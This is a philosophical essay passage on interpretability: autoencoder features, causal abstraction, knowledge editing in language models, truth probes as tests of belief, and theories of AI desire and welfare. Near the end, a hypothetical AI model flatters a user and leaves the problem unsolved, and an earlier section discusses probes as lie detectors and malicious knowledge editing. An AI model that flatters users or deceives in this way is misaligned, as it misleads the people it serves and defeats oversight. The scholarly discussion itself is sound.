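Interpretable features can turn up in networks that have learned nothing. Also in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated ratings of the features' interpretability were similar to those for trained transformers. Text has a lot of structure, and some of it survives when random layers scramble the tokens. An autoencoder can recover that structure even though no part of the network has learned to use it. A feature that reliably responds to legal language may therefore be more like a tree ring, which carries information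 the tree doesn't use, than a representation.

There is better evidence for the count features, because changing the activations they describe changes the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues also found much the same ranges with dictionaries of different sizes. Some features did split, though. Three covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, with one active for all line widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

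Even so, the ten features work like coordinates rather than ten separate symbols. They vary in strength, and the strengths of two neighbours together locate a point between them. If each feature could only be on or off, the model could distinguish perhaps 20 stretches of a line, too few to tell whether a short word fits. Reconstructing the averages from the features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

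At any one token the model has a single activation vector, so the vehicle for the count is a point on or near the curve rather than the whole curve. The curve is the range of such points, as the scale on a thermometer shows all the heights that the column can reach. The vehicle is therefore continuous, although the counts it stands for are whole numbers. Gurnee and colleagues consider it correct to describe the model through either features or the curve, but say that using features imposes a "complexity tax", because a simple rotation becomes many interactions among separate features.

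The word "feature" causes some of the confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a direction inside a model, which is a vehicle, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a content. The extra features in a larger dictionary may correspond to additional properties that the network represents, or they may only divide the same vehicles more finely.

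Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal, and researchers could likewise choose the description that suits their purpose. That seems right for the choice between ten features and a curve, but not every description is acceptable, because an autoencoder's entries for a random network don't describe anything the network has learned to use.

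### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interventions can also mislead if researchers have too much freedom in choosing what to change. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with intermediate steps and look for states in the network that correspond to those steps. For example, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and it has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. To test it, researchers run the network on another sentence, in which the giver is mentioned first. They copy the part of the state that supposedly holds this information into the run on the original sentence and check whether the answer changes to "Kristi".

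Researchers train a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps to find the right part of the state. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each input leaves a different state in every layer and that every output is reachable from some state.

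Shea's pebbles on Horse Guards Parade match the towns of India for much the same reason. If every sentence leaves the network in a distinct state, the map can label each state with whatever the algorithm requires. After someone edits a label, the map can convert it back into a state that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the experimenters credit to the network.

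Sutter and colleagues also tested this. With a complex enough map, they matched the algorithm for the mango sentence perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. These maps also worked on sentences held back from training, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn a perfect map from limited data or that it would work on new sentences. With linear maps, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect match.

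They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The design of transformers offers a partial answer. Attention heads and blocks of neurons start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a linear map is close to what these parts can do in one step when they read the stream. The answer is only partial because later steps are not linear and some information seems to be stored in non-linear form.

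This objection applies much less to the counting experiment, because Gurnee and colleagues replaced one average activation with another and did not train a map to produce the result they wanted. The Othello experiments also mostly avoid it, because the researchers trained the probes to read the board and not to produce legal moves. It applies least to the version in which Nanda and colleagues simply added a probe's direction.

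### Similar models and the Platonic hypothesis

Other language models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of freely available models on text with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78% of the line breaks, and a linear probe for the position in the line had an R² of 0.87. The GPT-2 models predicted at most 20% of the breaks, and the probe on the one GPT-2 model that T-Tech examined this way had an R² of only 0.36. Size does not explain the difference, because the small Pythia-410m predicted 64% and the much larger GPT-2-XL about 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. The models that break lines well generally have a clear curve, but these measurements are correlational.

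In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a much more general claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave different models the same inputs and compared which pairs of inputs each model represented as similar. Larger and better models matched each other more closely, even when one processed text and the other processed images. Huh and colleagues proposed that the models are converging because they all approximate the structure of the same reality.

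Landau and Keren object that such agreement does not establish what any of the states represent. Similarity in how two models organise their inputs is another kind of correlation, so it does not solve the disjunction problem. They recommend asking which states later parts of a model use, and how those states contribute to its successes and failures.

In a typeface where every letter is equally wide, a line's printed width rises with its number of characters. One model could have states for the number of characters and another for printed width, and both would treat the same pairs of lines as similar. We could tell them apart only in a typeface where "m" is wider than "i". Similarly shaped curves are even weaker evidence of shared content. Gurnee and colleagues note that researchers have found much the same rippled curves for colours, dates and years.

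The evidence for convergence has also weakened. Landau and Keren report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities for chance similarities. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. The agreement that remained was more local, and they call it Aristotelian. Huh and colleagues could still make the weaker claim that good models learn similar statistics about the data, which Landau and Keren do not dispute.

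### One count, two vehicles

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, complicates the question of whether a model uses its count. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers estimated how changes in the residual stream affect the model's chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave them one direction per word. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They could see which words were active there and swap one for another.

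They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages with fixed-width lines and set it different tasks. In each case, they replaced any number from 40 to 49 in the J-space with the corresponding number from 60 to 69. The results for one passage were as follows.

| Task | Numbers active in the J-space | Response before the exchange | Response after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
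| State the number of characters in a line | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. If the researchers had tested only line breaking, they might have concluded that the model does not use the count. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the curve did move the line breaks. If the two models work alike, the natural explanation is that the count has one vehicle for breaking lines and another for answering questions about it, and that the second appears only when a task requires it.

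A representation in the J-space can also be present without being used. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was active there regardless of the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The same replacement made no difference when the model was asked to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. So whether the model uses a state may depend on the task or the consumer, and we have to specify which one we mean.

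How much a state contributes to the activations is also a poor guide to how much the model uses it. The researchers took the model's full vector for a concept, such as a particular sport, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. Comparing two models' whole activations would therefore mostly measure differences that hardly affect what the models report.

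Some of these states are more flexible than anything researchers have found in the Othello network. The researchers replaced the state for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Over 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the replacement made the expected answer the most likely one in 76 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked worst for number words, perhaps because much of the model's processing of small numbers happens outside the J-space. The states that stand for countries can fairly be compared to Yetman's map of Toronto, which a driver can use for any journey. The curve of character counts looks more like the task-bound representations that Harding describes.

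## Stored facts and beliefs in language models

A language model that can name the capital of every country seems to have many beliefs. We usually talk as if beliefs were separate, so that someone could learn or forget the capital of Chad without any other belief changing. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks store information without containing separate beliefs of this kind. They concluded that there are no beliefs if human memory works like those networks.

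### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

The argument starts from three assumptions that Ramsey (who later set the job description challenge) and his co-authors find in everyday explanations of behaviour: beliefs are separate states, they have meanings, and each can cause something by itself. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but we assume that there is a fact about which one led him to the conclusion, or whether both did.

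Older computer models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave the rest alone, or check whether a particular search reached it.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to do a similar job. Its 16 input units received a sentence as a string of ones and zeros, with 11000011 for "dogs" and 00001111 for "have fur". These units fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. The network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither sentence was in its training set.

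A network of this design has only 73 adjustable numbers, and many of them contribute to every answer. No separate part of it stores the fact that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether that stored fact helped cause a given answer. They trained a second network, B, on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network we could point to the node added for the new proposition, but networks A and B differed in many places, and none of those differences could be identified as the new proposition. Both networks store the fact that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists, but a description of their weights would show nothing that they all share.

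Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if the best psychological theory of human memory turns out to be a network like this, then beliefs will turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not argue that human memory is such a network. Philosophers call the view that beliefs do not exist eliminativism.

They considered several ways of finding beliefs in the network. The storage might be separate but hard to see, like a document scattered over a computer's memory that a technician could still delete. They conceded that this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought that critics had to show it was likely. The belief might instead be the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the sentence comes in. But that pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas most readers have believed for years that kangaroos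 are marsupials. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all its dispositions depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive, as Clouseau's beliefs can be.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. This test does not require separate parts. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that Clouseau may have reasoned from the train alone, even though he would have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion if he had known nothing about the train. His belief about the train would then be the cause, but it would fail Clark's test.

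This is a good objection to Clark's test, but the question may still have an answer in a network. If a network is large enough to work out intermediate results, such as "he cannot have come by train", researchers could record whether that state appeared before the conclusion. They could then remove it while keeping every hotel-related state as it was in the original run, so that the second belief could not compensate for the removal. Network A has no such intermediate results, but a language model might.

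### Stich's challenge to Dennett

An interpretationist can reject the argument earlier, by denying that talk of beliefs is about inner parts. Stich argued in a 1988 commentary on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* that this position is unstable. He described three possible outcomes of research. If theories with sentence-like inner states prove correct, Fodor is right and beliefs are real states of the brain. If network theories prove correct and the older theories reduce to them, as some of chemistry reduces to physics, beliefs are still real states of the brain. If network theories prove correct without such a reduction, there are no beliefs.

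Stich read Dennett as expecting the third outcome but refusing to accept what followed from it. One of Dennett's reasons was that attributing beliefs predicts behaviour so well. Stich answered that discredited theories usually predict fairly well, since otherwise nobody would have accepted them. Another of Dennett's reasons was that people will go on talking about beliefs in court and at home. Stich replied that courts also speak of acts of God, and an atheist can use the phrase without believing in God.

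Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position between the two, which he calls mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its particles, but anyone who wants to know whether the chair will tip over has good reason to take it seriously. He argues that beliefs are patterns of a similar kind in what people do. They look more sharply separated than they are because we report them in discrete words.

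Dennett also thinks that such patterns can be causes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo. To predict the size of the crowd, we need to know what the sign leads people to believe, and the colour of its lettering matters much less. In *Two Contrasts* (Dennett 1991), he says that predicting people is more a craft than a theory. People can be very good at it and still have false ideas about why it works. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) supports him on this point, finding no sufficient reason to think that everyday psychology is committed to beliefs as inner causes.

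Stich is right that good predictions do not prove that a theory's entities exist. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets quite well with epicycles, circles that moved on other circles, though nothing in the sky moves the planets that way. But an astronomer who used epicycles only to describe where planets would appear had nothing to retract when the theory was abandoned. Similarly, if talk of beliefs describes only what people do and would do, Dennett's position seems tenable. Some questions may then have no answer. If nothing Clouseau would do or say depends on which belief he reasoned from, Dennett has no further fact to settle which one it was.

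Stich later came to doubt eliminativism too. If much of what we ordinarily assume about beliefs is false, we might conclude that there are no beliefs, or that beliefs exist and we were wrong about them, as astronomers were once wrong about planets. Choosing between these conclusions requires a theory of how wrong people can be about a thing and still be talking about it. Stich no longer thought there was a correct theory for such cases, so he suspected that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. His doubts concern only the step from false assumptions about beliefs to the conclusion that there are none, so researchers can still find out whether a network's stored facts are separate from one another.

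### Changing one fact in the weights

Facts stored across the same weights can still be separable, so that one can be changed without changing another. Suppose a unit has the two weights (11, −2), multiplies each by the matching number in its input and adds the results. As in the two-number example of the residual stream, (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 and (0.8, −0.6) gives 10. Both weights contribute to both answers. To turn the 5 into a 7, we can add twice the first input, (1.2, 1.6), to the weights, which changes both of them and makes them (12.2, −0.4). The first input now gives 7.32 − 0.32 = 7, and the second still gives 9.76 + 0.24 = 10.

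The edit leaves the second answer unchanged only because the two inputs are at right angles. An input of (1, 0) is not at right angles to the first input, so the edit changes its answer from 11 to 12.2.

In 2022 researchers used a similar method to edit facts in GPT models. To find where a fact was stored, they gave the model a sentence about the Space Needle that it would complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" so that the model could no longer do this. Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Restoring certain blocks of neurons in the middle layers was particularly effective. When the researchers changed the weights of one such block, the model lost that fact and gained another, much as Henry lost his belief about the keys. It gave the new answer even when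 they reworded the question, and facts about other subjects largely stayed the same.

The restoration test may not show where the model kept the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues edited different layers and found that an edit's success was essentially unrelated to how strongly the test pointed to that layer. They also designed a version of the editing task to match the test as closely as possible, with noisy inputs and the correct answer as the target. The test then did help predict which edits would work, but always editing a layer in the early to middle part of the model still worked better than using the test to choose one.

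A successful edit therefore does not show that its location is necessary for the fact, or that it is the best place for an edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* proposes judging a location by the best possible edit there, so that the result at least doesn't depend on which edit was chosen. The mismatch may arise because an edit leaves the old fact where it was and adds something that outweighs it. Since all layers add to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition in one layer could override another's contribution. In that case, researchers can write a separate new fact into a model even if training did not store the old one separately, and Ramsey and colleagues could accept the result.

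Editing a fact also tends not to change a model's answers to other questions that depend on it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a model that can name a country's new prime minister after an edit but does not update its answer about the prime minister's party. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT2-XL and Llama-2. The models usually gave the edited fact when asked for it directly, but they were substantially less accurate on questions that took several steps, and the gap was larger in smaller models. The gap also appeared when researchers put the new fact in the prompt, so changing the weights is not the only cause.

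People also miss consequences of their beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry might believe the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But if he used the belief only to answer the question "Where are the keys?", we would start to doubt that he had it. The edited fact about the prime minister is thus too separate to be a belief, whereas Network A's facts were not separate enough.

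Researchers disagree about what causes this gap. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* attributes it to methods that treat each fact as an isolated unit in particular layers. Its method instead finds the paths that a model uses for reasoning and edits along them. CaKE, a 2025 method, is based on the idea that standard edits never make the model practise using the new fact. If either explanation is right, the gap comes more from how researchers edit models than from how models store what they learn in training.

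Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder to edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with most methods that change the weights, 100 successive edits reduced such models' accuracy on reasoning tests almost to zero. The AlphaEdit method did less damage but was weaker at confining an edit to its target and at extending it to related questions. *CRANE* (2026) examined reasoning models that take images as well as text. Some of these models produced reasoning that disputed the edited fact because it contradicted other information. Edits deep enough to generalise also destroyed the format of the models' written reasoning, while shallower edits left it intact but did not generalise.

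The damage from 100 edits is evidence for Ramsey and colleagues, because a person can learn 100 facts without losing the ability to do arithmetic. We would expect this damage if most facts resemble the input (1, 0) in the example, because each edit would slightly disturb many other facts and the disturbances would add up. The arguing is evidence against them, because someone who woke up convinced that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would soon notice a conflict with other things they knew about Paris and try to resolve it. In their 1990 argument, Ramsey and colleagues treat separateness as all or nothing, but facts in language models seem to be separate to some degree.

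### Four standards for a belief

Whatever a model knows while idle is stored in its weights, but researchers who look for beliefs usually study its activations while it processes a sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what conditions an activation pattern must meet to count as a belief. They are looking for a pattern that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that the model uses when generating text.

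Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour work badly on it. Economists can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar for a correct bet, but a language model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also pointed out that models did little besides produce text. That reason has weakened as models have begun carrying out long tasks with software tools, but researchers can still directly access every internal state of a model, which they cannot do with a person.

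Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a system trained to predict text could track truth as a means to that goal. They reply to critics who deny this that the denial confuses a system's goal with its means. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth about some things helped them do it.

They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

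| Standard | What it requires | Results for truth probes, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Over 80% right on plain statements of common facts, 40–60% once negations were added |
| Coherence | Readings fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | Readings changed unreliably when a sentence contained "not" |
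| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject | The direction for truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Edits changed verdicts of "true" and "false", with few tests of anything wider |

The first row concerns a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". One possible explanation of the drop is that such a probe learns to detect whether the words in a sentence usually go together. "Paris" and "capital of France" go together just as well in "Paris is not the capital of France". So if the probe classified 80% of plain statements correctly in this way, it would classify only 20% of the negated ones correctly, and half of an equal mixture. The probes did poorly even after some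 training on other negated sentences.

More varied sentences would help, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that accuracy can ever be enough. Researchers can check a probe only on questions with settled answers, and there the true statements are nearly the same as the ones that are easy to verify online, or the ones that scientists accept. A probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would pass the test but mislead us on disputed questions, where we most want to know what a model believes.

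We can check whether a system's probabilities are coherent without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system that gives this a probability of 0.6 must give its negation 0.4. Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train a probe without labeling any statements as true or false. But many other properties are about as coherent as truth. For example, a probe that tracked what is true in some consistent work of fiction would also give readings for a statement and its negation that add up to 1.

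Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not use a probe trained on cities to find out what it believes about plants. A pattern that now looks piecemeal might look uniform with better techniques.

Use is the hardest standard to test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a possible test in which someone tells a model that it is raining, that they don't want to get wet, and that they could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it along the supposed direction of truth until it reads as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it would give some protection, that is evidence that the model was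 using the representation as a belief. In a second example, the researchers do the same to "75 is bigger than 50", and the model recommends a $75 record player over a $50 one on the grounds that it is cheaper.

Both tests are imagined, and a real one would need a control. A model that recommended the apple after the edit might only have become confused, so researchers would have to check that its other judgements, such as whether newspapers dissolve in rain, stayed the same. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version. They asked models whether a statement was true, and changed the answers by altering the activations along a direction for truth. This is evidence that the models use that direction to answer such questions, but it doesn't show whether they also rely on it when they give advice without being asked about truth.

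A wider test is difficult because a believer's actions also depend on its goals. An honest adviser and a swindler both benefit from true beliefs but use them to give different advice. Researchers who do not know what a model is trying to do therefore cannot always predict how its behaviour will change.

These difficulties affect lie detection. As Williams and colleagues explain, philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker does not believe. Suppose a model writes that a treatment works while a probe classifies the claim as false. If the probe reads the model's beliefs, the model is lying, but if it reads what most people accept, the model may only be disagreeing with them.

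### Three theories of belief

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether ChatGPT has beliefs and desires. They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but are less sure that models have the robust dispositions to act that nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires. A model may tell one user that the earth is round and another, who has asked it to play a character, that it is flat, so it is unclear whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests that the outputs are stable enough, but does not prove it.

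Representationalists will want more than a representation of some kind. Williams and colleagues report the philosopher David Chalmers's point that talk of "features" hides the difference between representing an object or property and representing a whole fact. A model could have one state for Paris and another for capital cities without having a state for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The system's attitude to the fact also matters. Believing that a house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, although both are attitudes to the same proposition.

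Chalmers calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. Ideally, it would produce a log of everything a system believes and wants as it works. A truth probe falls short of this because it classifies sentences that the experimenter supplies, while a log would have to show which propositions the model was considering when nobody had supplied any.

Interpretationists start from behaviour instead. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to ChatGPT by asking which beliefs and desires would best explain what it does. On this view, internal states matter only as evidence of what the system would do in other circumstances. Dispositionalists, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, also consider what a system would do, but without seeking the best overall explanation. They hold that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that typically go with believing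 it. These may include dispositions to reason and feel in certain ways, as well as to act.

The model with an edited fact about the prime minister separates the three views.

| Theory | What believing requires | Does the edited model believe that the new person is prime minister? |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An inner state with that content in the right role | Only if the edit created a state that does more than produce one answer |
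| Interpretationism | The belief is part of the best explanation of the system's behaviour | Depends on how many of its answers and actions fit, and there may be no definite fact |
| Dispositionalism | Enough of the typical dispositions | Partly |

It seems most natural to say that the model partly believes the edited fact, and a dispositionalist can say this most easily. But this description doesn't explain the failure. To predict which other questions the model will get wrong, we need to know which internal paths the edit affected, and a representationalist would have looked for those from the start.

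A further test of belief is whether a system revises its conclusions when a premise changes. People who learn that a premise was false usually give up the conclusions they drew from it. *DeltaLogic* (2026) gave small language models a reasoning problem and then changed one premise. Some kept their old answers, some switched to uncertain answers, and some mostly revised correctly but occasionally reversed an answer that should have stayed the same. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether believers must meet any standard of this kind. Dispositionalists and interpretationists would have more reason to insist on one, since changing one's mind for good reasons is a large part of how believers behave. *DeltaLogic* tested only small models, so its results are weak evidence about the most capable ones.

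### Desires and moral standing

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, one important account of harm is based on desires. On this view, a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what they want. Beliefs alone are not enough, because a system that represented millions of facts but wanted nothing could not be better or worse off. If a model has desires, though, frustrating them might harm it, so whether it has any welfare could depend on which theory of desire we accept.

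To decide whether a model has desires, a representationalist would look inside it for states that represent outcomes and steer the model towards them. An interpretationist would require only behaviour that desires explain well. So if two systems behaved alike in all circumstances but only one contained such states, the representationalist would say that only that one could be harmed, while the interpretationist would say that both could. Block's look-up table suggests that the interpretationist's answer is too generous. Anyone who credits the table with Aunt Bertha's beliefs should presumably also credit it with her wish to see her sister at Christmas, and would then have to worry about harming the table by frustrating that wish.

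Interpretationism can also leave welfare indefinite. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each makes some wrong predictions and dismisses them as noise, and over the years they predict her behavior equally well. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, even when they disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself.

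The same could be true of an AI assistant. One observer says that it wants to solve its users' problems, and another says that it wants their approval. The two desires usually lead to the same behaviour. But when the assistant flatters a user and leaves the problem unsolved, the first observer thinks its desire has been frustrated and the second thinks its desire has been satisfied. If neither observer is right, there is no fact about whether the assistant is better off. A representationalist could hope to settle the question by finding out which outcome the assistant's inner states represent.

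Ramsey and colleagues say that their argument applies to desires as well as beliefs. If it succeeded for human minds, the desire account would imply that nobody has any welfare, which is a strong reason to reject either the argument or the account. A toothache would still hurt if there were no desires, so people who think that welfare consists of pleasure and pain can accept eliminativism about desires without concluding that nothing can be harmed. They will want to know whether a model feels anything.

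None of the three theories answers that question for language models. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that being harmed may require full consciousness in addition to beliefs and desires. We can learn how a model stores and uses information by editing a fact or reading a truth probe, but not whether it has experiences. Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism comes closest, because the dispositions it counts include some to feel, such as feeling surprised when a belief turns out to be false. A model without experiences would lack those but might still have enough of the others to count as a believer.
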